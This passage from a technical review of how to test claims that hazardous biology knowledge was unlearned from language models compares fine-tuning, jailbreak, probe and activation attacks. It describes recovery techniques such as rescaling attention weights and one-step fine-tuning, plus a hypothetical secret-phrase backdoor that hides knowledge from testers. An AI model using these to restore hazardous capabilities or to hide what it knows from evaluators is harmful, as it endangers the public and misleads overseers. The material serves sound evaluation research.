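| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU | Severe damage to the whole model | 0 to 1.2 points |

A small gain in accuracy after fine-tuning can mean that the method never removed anything or that it broke the model. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to chance, but they also increased perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on WikiText by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. These models would rank among the most robust if the test measured only how much accuracy they regained.

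Judging methods by how many points an attack regains also favours those that lowered the score only slightly in the first place. DPO had lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by 9% of its original value and RMU by 48%, so the attack had much less to restore in the DPO model. The tester should report the score before unlearning, after unlearning and after the attack, along with a measure of general ability.

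Using a single budget lets researchers compare many models with little compute. Ataee and Triantafillou say that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and they claim only to rank the models at this budget. But the ranking can change with the budget. Glarou and Jaggi compared two versions of a suppressed model with 224 million parameters. In one, ordinary training and suppression shared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, and in the other, each had its own. Before any attack, the shared version was much worse on PubMed, with an extra loss of 25.2 compared with 8.1. Yet it needed fewer tokens to reach parity, 2.47 times as many as the filtered baseline, compared with 3.35 times for the other version.

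Rankings can also change at large fine-tuning budgets. Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack to 8 million tokens for the models with 521 million parameters and to 16 million for those with 1.03 billion. At these budgets, the suppressed models no longer had an advantage over token filtering on medical questions at either size. A tester who stopped much earlier could have missed this.

A full recovery curve avoids both mistakes. The tester trains the unlearned model, the original and a filtered baseline, and scores each at budgets that grow by a constant factor, such as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. The best learning rate may depend on the attack's length, so the tester should search for it again at each budget and plot the best result. This takes much more compute than a single attack, so a sensible compromise is to test many methods at one budget and draw full curves for the few that do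 well.

### Attackers who know the defence

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) compared unlearning methods after limiting each to the same amount of damage, stopping once the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text had moved a fixed distance from the original's. This prevents a method from appearing robust just because it has harmed the model more. The attacker then trained the model for ten passes over 250 to 447 examples. The paper reports the attacker's best result at any point in that training, since a real attacker would keep the best version.

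RepSelect, an unlearning method, is based on the observation that fine-tuning attacks and earlier unlearning methods mostly change the same directions in a model's activations. These are the strongest directions on hazardous text, and they also occur in harmless text. RepSelect weakens them in its own updates, so it mainly changes directions specific to the unlearning target.

Sondej and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker that knows this. The attacker estimates the shared directions from its own data and weakens them in its updates too, to concentrate training where RepSelect made its changes. The table shows the average per-token probability the model gives to the right answer or, for animal abuse, to a harmful reply.

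| Model and target | Before the attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hazardous biology | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, hazardous biology | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

The adaptive attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning every time. Sondej and colleagues conclude that knowing the defence gives an attacker no advantage, but the experiment shows only that using this knowledge to restrict the attacker's training in one particular way made the attack weaker. Another attacker might use the same knowledge differently, and the researchers invite others to try.

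The result for ordinary fine-tuning is also somewhat biased towards the defence. Sondej and colleagues chose the settings for every method, including their own, by picking those that best withstood this attack. That makes the comparison between methods fair, but an attacker with a different training set-up might recover more of what was removed. A tester should include at least one attack that the developer didn't use for tuning.

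Sondej and colleagues' main result also depends on its baseline. After the attack, RepSelect's reduction in answer probability was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best competing method, but on animal abuse it was only about 13% of the original probability. They point out that small reductions multiply over a long answer, so a 50-token reply would become about a thousand times less likely. That calculation applies to one exact wording, and a model can give the same harmful reply in many other words.

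### Does the attacked model still work?

Many testers count an attack as successful only if the model remains useful afterwards. An attacker who wants help with a long laboratory project gains little from a model that names the right pathogen but can no longer follow instructions. Fine-tuning can make a model less useful. When Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model with 521 million parameters reached parity on PubMed, its extra loss on general exam questions had risen from 0.28 to 0.71, while the filtered model's had risen only from 0.06 to 0.15.

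Counting only attacks that leave the model useful is appropriate for testing a claim that a capability has been removed, provided that the tester sets the required level of general ability before the attack. It isn't appropriate for a claim that a person's address is gone from the weights, because an attacker who wants only the address doesn't need the model to work afterwards. The tester should therefore report both the strongest attack overall and the strongest one that leaves the model useful.

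### Why the budget belongs in the claim

Whether a model resists fine-tuning depends on the attacker's budget. An attacker with enough data and compute can discard the weights and train the same architecture from scratch, so no removal method can make recovering the target take more data and compute than training a new model. In practice, attackers need far less. All of Glarou and Jaggi's models reached parity, and the most resistant one took 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the text used to pretrain it.

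Even O'Brien and colleagues' long attack was small compared with the original training. It used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train each model. One run took 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, while training the model took more than 15,000. For many attackers, finding the text would be harder than running the attack. The attack used a ready-made collection of about 24,000 papers, and someone who had to assemble it would need to know which papers matter.

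An attacker who has a paper containing the answer can also put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when given such a passage, though circuit breaking reduced this. When the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage, every defence they tested failed. A fine-tuning budget should therefore also state which documents the attacker may put in the prompt.

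Glarou and Jaggi's result for their largest model is an example of a complete claim. An attacker who trains the model on PubMed text with Muon, and searches for the best learning rate, needs about 2.09 million tokens to match an unfiltered model's loss on new PubMed text, compared with 0.10 million for a filtered baseline. Someone with a better attack may need fewer.

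## Whether passing a stronger test covers the weaker ones

By the ordering argument, a removal claim that holds against everyone with a model's weights also holds against chat users, because anyone with the weights can write prompts too. But a model that withstands a fine-tuning run still needs prompt tests, because fine-tuning it once tests only one of the many attacks that weight access permits.

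As before, S is the best score that any attacker in a class could reach. Write T for the best score that the tester's own attacks reached. Apart from sampling error, T can't exceed S, because the tester's attacks belong to the class. For chat users and weight holders this gives

T_chat ≤ S_chat ≤ S_weights, and T_weights ≤ S_weights.

Neither line gives an upper bound on S_chat in terms of T_weights. If a tester's fine-tuning reaches only 28% on four-choice questions, S_weights and S_chat could both still be 60%.

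An attack that succeeds with weaker access also counts against claims about stronger access. If a jailbreak reaches 60%, then S_chat and S_weights are both at least 60%, and a claim against weight holders fails along with the claim against chat users. A tester who doubts a claim about published weights can therefore start with the easiest attack. Supporting the claim requires trying every kind of attack the access allows and reporting the highest score, which covers the weaker tests because their attacks are included.

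A model that resists full fine-tuning doesn't necessarily resist LoRA. Full fine-tuning could produce any model that LoRA can, since LoRA adds a matrix to the existing weights. But a full fine-tuning run follows different gradients and may never reach that model. This is how a model trained with Tamper Attack Resistance can withstand some full fine-tuning and still be vulnerable to LoRA.

### Levels that don't form a single scale

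Linear probes come first in the usual list of attackers and ordinary prompts come third, but neither covers the other. Suppose an early layer holds x₁ and x₂ from the earlier product example, so that a linear probe on it learns nothing about Y. The later layers can compute

|x₁ + x₂| − 1,

which is +1 when the numbers are equal and −1 when they differ, so it equals Y. Two ordinary network units are enough to compute it. The model can then state Y correctly to anyone who asks, because its own computation has made the information usable.

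A model can also pass a prompt test but fail a linear reading of its activations. Łucki and colleagues' DPO model withheld answers that the logit lens found in its activations.

The two attackers are more closely related at the last layer, where the model scores the letters A to D by multiplying its final hidden state by a matrix. Because this operation is linear, some linear probe at that layer makes the same choice among the four letters as the model does. But a probe test covers only the prompts on which the tester recorded activations, and a newly trained probe may miss information that the model's own output step uses.

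At other neighbouring levels, too, a model can pass the stronger test but fail the weaker one. A nonlinear probe built on one kernel may miss what a linear probe finds. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning for a long time, but they resisted changes to their activations poorly when tested with multiple-choice questions.

### Ranking observations and ranking observers

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines the Blackwell order, in which one observation is more informative than another if it is more useful in every decision problem. David Blackwell gave an equivalent condition in 1953: observation A is at least as informative as observation B exactly when someone who has A can reproduce B by processing A further, using random steps if needed but no other access to the target (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014, *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*).

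A model's weights are at least as informative as its replies, since anyone with the weights can run the model. This holds only if the provider adds nothing that the attacker lacks. If a chat service also searches the web or a private database, its replies may contain facts that aren't in the weights.

The Blackwell order leaves many pairs of leaks unranked, and counting bits doesn't determine which leak is stronger. Suppose the right answers to a set of questions are spread evenly over four options. One leak always reveals whether the answer is among the first two options or the last two, which is one bit per question. Another reveals the exact answer to 40% of the questions and nothing about the rest, which averages 0.8 bits per question.

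| What the attacker needs | One-bit leak | 0.8-bit leak |
|---|---|---|
| The exact answer | right 50% of the time | right 55% of the time |
| Which half contains it | right 100% of the time | right 70% of the time |

The leak with fewer bits is worse if the harm comes from exact answers. The general reason, given in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017), is that a channel's value depends on how much of its information is relevant to the decision.

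Bertschinger and Rauh also prove that two observations need not have a least upper bound in this order. Having both observations covers each of them, but there may be no weakest observation that covers both. A tester can always cover two unranked kinds of access by testing an attacker who has both, though that test may be stricter than either claim requires.

Blackwell's order ranks observations by how informative they are to an observer with unlimited computing power. In the product example, the early layer is at least as informative as anything the later layers compute from it, yet a linear attacker learns nothing from the early layer and everything from the later result. Inclusion of predictive families, as Xu and colleagues define them, instead ranks observers given the same observation.

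Comparing two attackers requires both rankings at once. Say the weaker attacker observes X and uses family V, while the stronger one observes X′ and uses family V′. The stronger attacker covers the weaker if

X = t(X′) for some function t, and V′ contains f(t(·)) for every f in V.

The stronger attacker can then make every prediction the weaker one can, at the same penalty. If both families also contain every constant predictor, the earlier three-step proof gives I_V(X→Y) ≤ I_V′(X′→Y). For an attacker who has the weights, t is running the unmodified model on a prompt. A fine-tuning test doesn't satisfy the condition if it never runs the unmodified model, or runs it with only one standard prompt.

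Goel and colleagues use the Blackwell order to justify their audit. They write that after successful unlearning, neither the original nor the unlearned representation should be sufficient for the other, where "sufficient" means at least as informative about the target. They are right that the unlearned representation must not be sufficient for the original, but wrong about the reverse. If the unlearned representation is independent of the target, anyone can imitate it by drawing at random from its distribution, so the original is sufficient for it. Their condition would therefore reject a perfect removal.

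They also describe audits as rising "levels of assurance", from checks on behaviour to inspection of the model's internals, which they compare to reviewing source code. This is a fair ranking of access. But because of the gaps in their estimate described earlier, a model could pass the audit and still answer a prompt that the tester never tried.

### A secret phrase

An attacker with less access than the tester may know something the tester does not. For example, an unlearning method could make a model fail on a hazardous subject unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, and also make the model very hard to fine-tune. A tester who has the weights but not the phrase might retrain the model on some of the removed facts, find that the others don't come back, and report that they are probably gone. A chat user who knows the phrase could then recover all of them with one prompt.

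The tester couldn't find the phrase by trying every possibility, because six words drawn at random from a list of 7,776 can form about 2.2 × 10²³ phrases. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

Passing a test against an attacker who has the weights but doesn't know the right phrase doesn't rule out a successful attack by a chat user who knows it. The attacker with the weights could type the phrase by luck, so the set of all conceivable attacks with weight access includes the successful one. But a realistic set includes only attacks that someone could find with the knowledge they have.

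The example is hypothetical because it needs a defence that withstands serious fine-tuning. Published defences tend to fail once the attacker chooses a suitable learning rate or switches to LoRA, and such an attack might well unlock the hidden knowledge too. If a lasting defence did appear, Deeb and Roger's retraining test would become much less informative, because a model could resist retraining with the facts still in its weights, whether or not anyone had built in a phrase to unlock them. A tester who can inspect the developer's unlearning data and code is more likely to notice such a phrase than one who sees only the finished model.

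### From probes to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can succeed where every probe fails. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove this with a model that has one weight, a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the target Y equals X, and the representation is Z = aX. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so Z is 0 for every input and no probe can learn anything about Y from it. Adding a fixed perturbation to Z doesn't help either, because the result is still the same for every input.

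The attacker trains the model on labelled examples with the loss

½(aX − Y)² = ½(a − 1)².

At a = 0 the gradient is −1, so one step of size 1 sets a to 1, and the model predicts Y perfectly. A guarantee based only on the mutual information between Z and Y therefore doesn't ensure that an attacker will need more than one step.

This attack may not recover anything. A model that never saw the target could also have a = 0 and would learn just as quickly, so a comparison with a filtered baseline would show no gap. The example shows that a target no probe finds isn't necessarily slow to relearn, but it isn't evidence that a model with clean representations is hiding something.

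Two models can behave identically on every prompt and still differ under fine-tuning. Suppose each model's output is u·v, the product of two weights. The first model's weights are both 1 and the second's are 8 and 1/8, so both models output 1. A small training step changes the output in proportion to u² + v², which is 2 for the first model and about 64 for the second. The second model therefore starts to learn about 32 times as fast at the same learning rate.

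Language models contain similar products, because their attention layers multiply vectors called queries by vectors called keys. An attacker can multiply the query weights by a number α and divide the key weights by α without changing any output. This requires one pass over those weights and no data.

Rosati and colleagues tested this rescaling on a very small BERT model after an unlearning procedure had lowered its accuracy on the target task from 91.7% to about 53%, where chance is 50%. A logistic probe on the last layer extracted 0.115 nats of V-information from the unlearned model, less than the 0.140 nats it extracted from a network with random weights. Recovery took 280 training steps at the original scale and 25 at α = 32, with the same training batches and set of learning rates. The probes' V-information was the same at both scales, and no prompt or probe on the model's layers could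 detect the rescaling. The 11-fold difference in recovery steps is only a rough figure because it comes from a single random seed.

They then used the same rescaling to challenge *Deep Ignorance*. They trained O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model and the more strongly filtered one on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates, three times each, using plain gradient descent.

| Model and scale | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
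|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original scale | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, original scale | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The held-out scores only partly support Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured is simply an artefact of how the weights are scaled. Rescaling the filtered model closed about 9 of the 15 points between it and the unfiltered model, and three runs are too few to tell whether the remaining 6 points are real. The comparison also gives a faster scale only to the filtered model, although an attacker could look for one for the unfiltered model too. The attack used 293 updates of plain gradient descent, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps. The experiment does establish that a tester who measures slow recovery should try several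 scales for both the baseline and the model under test.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues measured how well fine-tuning covers prompting in practice. They tested 65 models. Eight came from successive stages of each of their eight unlearning methods for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and one had been published by other researchers. Besides the five attacks on the input, they used six others on every model. These perturbed the embeddings, perturbed the hidden states, pruned 15% of the weights, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, fine-tuned on biology papers with LoRA, or fine-tuned all the weights on biology papers.

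The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the version of each method that best combined low accuracy with general ability.

| Method | Plain questions | Best attack on the input | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
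| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Changing activations or weights beat changing the input on all eight unlearned models, by 7 to 40 points. But on the original model, the best prompt reached 75% and nothing else exceeded 71%. A tester who had run only the six stronger attacks would have underestimated what prompts could do on that model.

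The methods also rank differently against prompts than against the stronger attacks. Gradient difference and Tamper Attack Resistance left models that could barely write fluent text. Among the other six methods, Representation Rerouting did best against prompts, with 28%, but its 66% against the stronger attacks was the second-worst result. RMU came fourth against prompts and did best against the stronger attacks.

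Principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities behind a table of numbers, produced the three components that account for 89% of the variation in attack success. The most important component separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from everything else. The analysis uses only linear combinations, so needing three components doesn't strictly rule out a single scale with curved relationships. The changes in rank are more direct evidence against a single scale.

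Success rates for the five input attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so running all five adds fairly little. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text behaved much like the input attacks that don't use gradients. LoRA and full fine-tuning were less alike than input attacks and hidden-state attacks were, which is another reason to run both.

The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also had an input attack that most of the researchers couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

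These counts suggest that a fine-tuning score usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve. They are much weaker evidence that a model that passes a fine-tuning test will also resist prompts, because almost none of the models passed. Testing this would require finding models that withstand fine-tuning and then searching for prompts that work on them. Tamper Attack Resistance is the only method in the table that comes close to withstanding fine-tuning, and it badly damaged the model. The 65 models are also not independent, since most come in groups of eight from the same training run.

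A stronger prompt attack can also change the result. In a smaller experiment, Che and colleagues tested nine versions of the same Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. They used Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. The success of fine-tuning attacks correlated with Cascade's success but generally didn't exceed it. Passing a fine-tuning test may therefore not show that a model resists multi-turn attacks, even if it shows that the model resists single-prompt ones.

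The weight attacks used very little training. One took a single training step on 64 excerpts from biology papers that the benchmark's creators class as non-hazardous, and it raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. So little harmless text is very unlikely to have taught the models the answers. According to the paper, all the fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but its list of settings also includes runs of up to 50 steps and 400 examples. This discrepancy doesn't affect the single-step result.

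All of this evidence comes from one base model and mostly one benchmark. Che and colleagues also tried to predict scores on a separate biology evaluation from the AI Security Institute. The success of most attacks on WMDP-Bio added little to the prediction after they accounted for the models' WMDP-Bio scores without an attack. They left out translated prompts and prompts with many solved examples because these had consistently failed in their set-up. Jang and colleagues' use of Hindi filler text shows that an unusual prompt can work where translation doesn't.

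### What a standard suite covers

A tester can now run many of the stronger attacks with published software. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit and uses it to run nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. Eight fine-tune the model. Two of those use harmless data, three use harmful data in various forms, and three are types of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular style of jailbreak. The ninth perturbs embeddings while the model runs.

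For each pair of model and attack, the software tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the most harmful result that lowers the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the most harmful setting for full fine-tuning on the model Qwen3-8B reduced its score from 59% to 18%.

Hossain and colleagues measure harm with StrongREJECT, which scores replies to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the reply is. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. One type of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, but other attacks were stronger on the remaining seven, so testing with only one of the nine attacks would understate the harm some models can do.

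The toolkit also includes a defence that works only against attacks with a small budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, every defence they tuned this way still scored 0.82 or higher. They also cite a review that found developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

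The suite leaves much about removal claims untested. Its nine attacks include neither probes nor a search for prompts that work on the unmodified model. The experiments cover models trained to refuse, not models that are supposed to lack the knowledge. StrongREJECT would be a poor measure of removal, because a model that complies and confidently invents the details could score well. The toolkit can test models whose knowledge has been removed, but the tester would have to add questions with known answers and a filtered baseline. Most of the 21 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. In early tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to attack.

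### Which passes carry over

In the table below, "proved" means that the implication follows from the definitions, and "false" means that there is at least one counterexample.

| If these attacks fail | do these fail too? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every predictor in a family with all the constants | Every predictor in a smaller such family, on the same vectors: **proved** | The larger family contains every predictor in the smaller one |
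| Every attack in a class | Every attack in a smaller class, with the same fixed baseline: **proved** | The best score in the larger class is at least as high |
| The nonlinear probes that a tester trained | Linear probes: **false** | A kernel may lack linear features, and training may fail |
| Linear probes on one layer | Ordinary prompts: **false** | Later layers can compute the target |
| Ordinary prompts | Linear readings of activations: **false** | A model can withhold what its activations contain |
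| Ordinary prompts | Jailbreaks: **false** | A search raised the DPO model from 28% to 49% |
| An automated jailbreak search | Ordinary prompts: **false** | A search can miss a simple prompt that works |
| Reading activations with the logit lens | Changing activations: **false** | RMU gave 32% when read and 65% when changed |
| Every probe on a representation | Fine-tuning: **false** | Rosati and colleagues' one-weight model learns in one step |
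| A small fine-tuning attack | A larger one: **false** | Booster held at 64 steps with little harmful data and failed at full strength |
| A particular set of fine-tuning runs | Changing activations: **false** | Filtered models resisted training better than changed activations |
| A particular set of fine-tuning runs | Prompts: **supported by experiment** | Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of 65 models, and on 60 of 65 against a hidden attack, but few models passed |

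The two proved rows concern whole families or classes, which nobody can test exhaustively, while the other rows concern attacks that a tester can run. So in practice, each level that matters to a claim needs its own test.

### A worked report

Suppose a developer has unlearned hazardous biology from a model with 8 billion parameters and wants to offer it through a text-only chat service. The model and figures are invented. The tester has the original model, a filtered baseline of the same size, and 1,000 four-choice questions not used in the unlearning or the attacks. Before starting, the tester and the developer agree that an attack succeeds if it raises accuracy above 35%. The tester knows which unlearning method the developer used but has no secret phrase.

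| Attack | Budget | Original | Unlearned | Filtered baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Every layer, 4,000 other questions | 58% | 28% | 27% |
| Nonlinear probes | Best of ten, same questions | 60% | 33% | 29% |
| Ordinary prompts | Best of 20 wordings | 66% | 27% | 28% |
| Jailbreak search | Best of five runs, 10,000 queries each | 67% | 31% | 29% |
| Changed activations | 600 passes, 64 other questions | 67% | 44% | 31% |
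| Fine-tuning | 100 steps | 67% | 30% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning | 1,000 steps | 68% | 47% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning | 10,000 steps | 69% | 63% | 52% |

The fine-tuning rows show the better result from LoRA and full fine-tuning, with the learning rate tuned separately for each budget. On a general exam, the original model scored 63% and the unlearned model 61%. The jailbreak search on the unlearned model reached 27% after 100 queries, 29% after 1,000 and 31% after 10,000.

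With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points at 95% confidence. The jailbreak result of 31% is below the 35% limit even with that margin. The nonlinear probes' 33% could be as high as 36%, so the tester should call that level undecided and use more questions if anyone plans to release the vectors.

These figures support the following sentence:

"A tester who knew the unlearning method but no secret phrase tried 20 ordinary wordings and five automated searches of 10,000 queries each. On 1,000 new questions, the unlearned model scored at most 31%, compared with 67% for the original model and 25% for guessing. Its score on a general exam fell from 63% to 61%."

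The removal claim specifies the access, methods, budget and prior knowledge used in the test, and it includes the results of the tester's attacks. It does not guarantee that other attackers will do no better. The developer should publish the three jailbreak scores next to the claim, because jailbreak success was still rising when the search ended.

Withstanding short fine-tuning did not mean that the model would withstand weaker attacks. It scored 30% after 100 steps, which was a pass, but changing its activations brought the score to 44%. Someone who had run only the short fine-tuning attack, believing it to be the strongest test on the list, would have missed this. The pass at 100 steps also didn't indicate that the score would reach 47% at 1,000.

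These results also don't support the claim "The hazardous knowledge is no longer in the weights." Changing activations raised the unlearned model's score 13 points higher than the filtered baseline's, and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning raised it 12 points higher. Both models underwent the same attacks with the same training text, so the unlearned model most likely still held some of the answers. If someone stole the weights, the 31% in the developer's sentence would no longer describe the risk.
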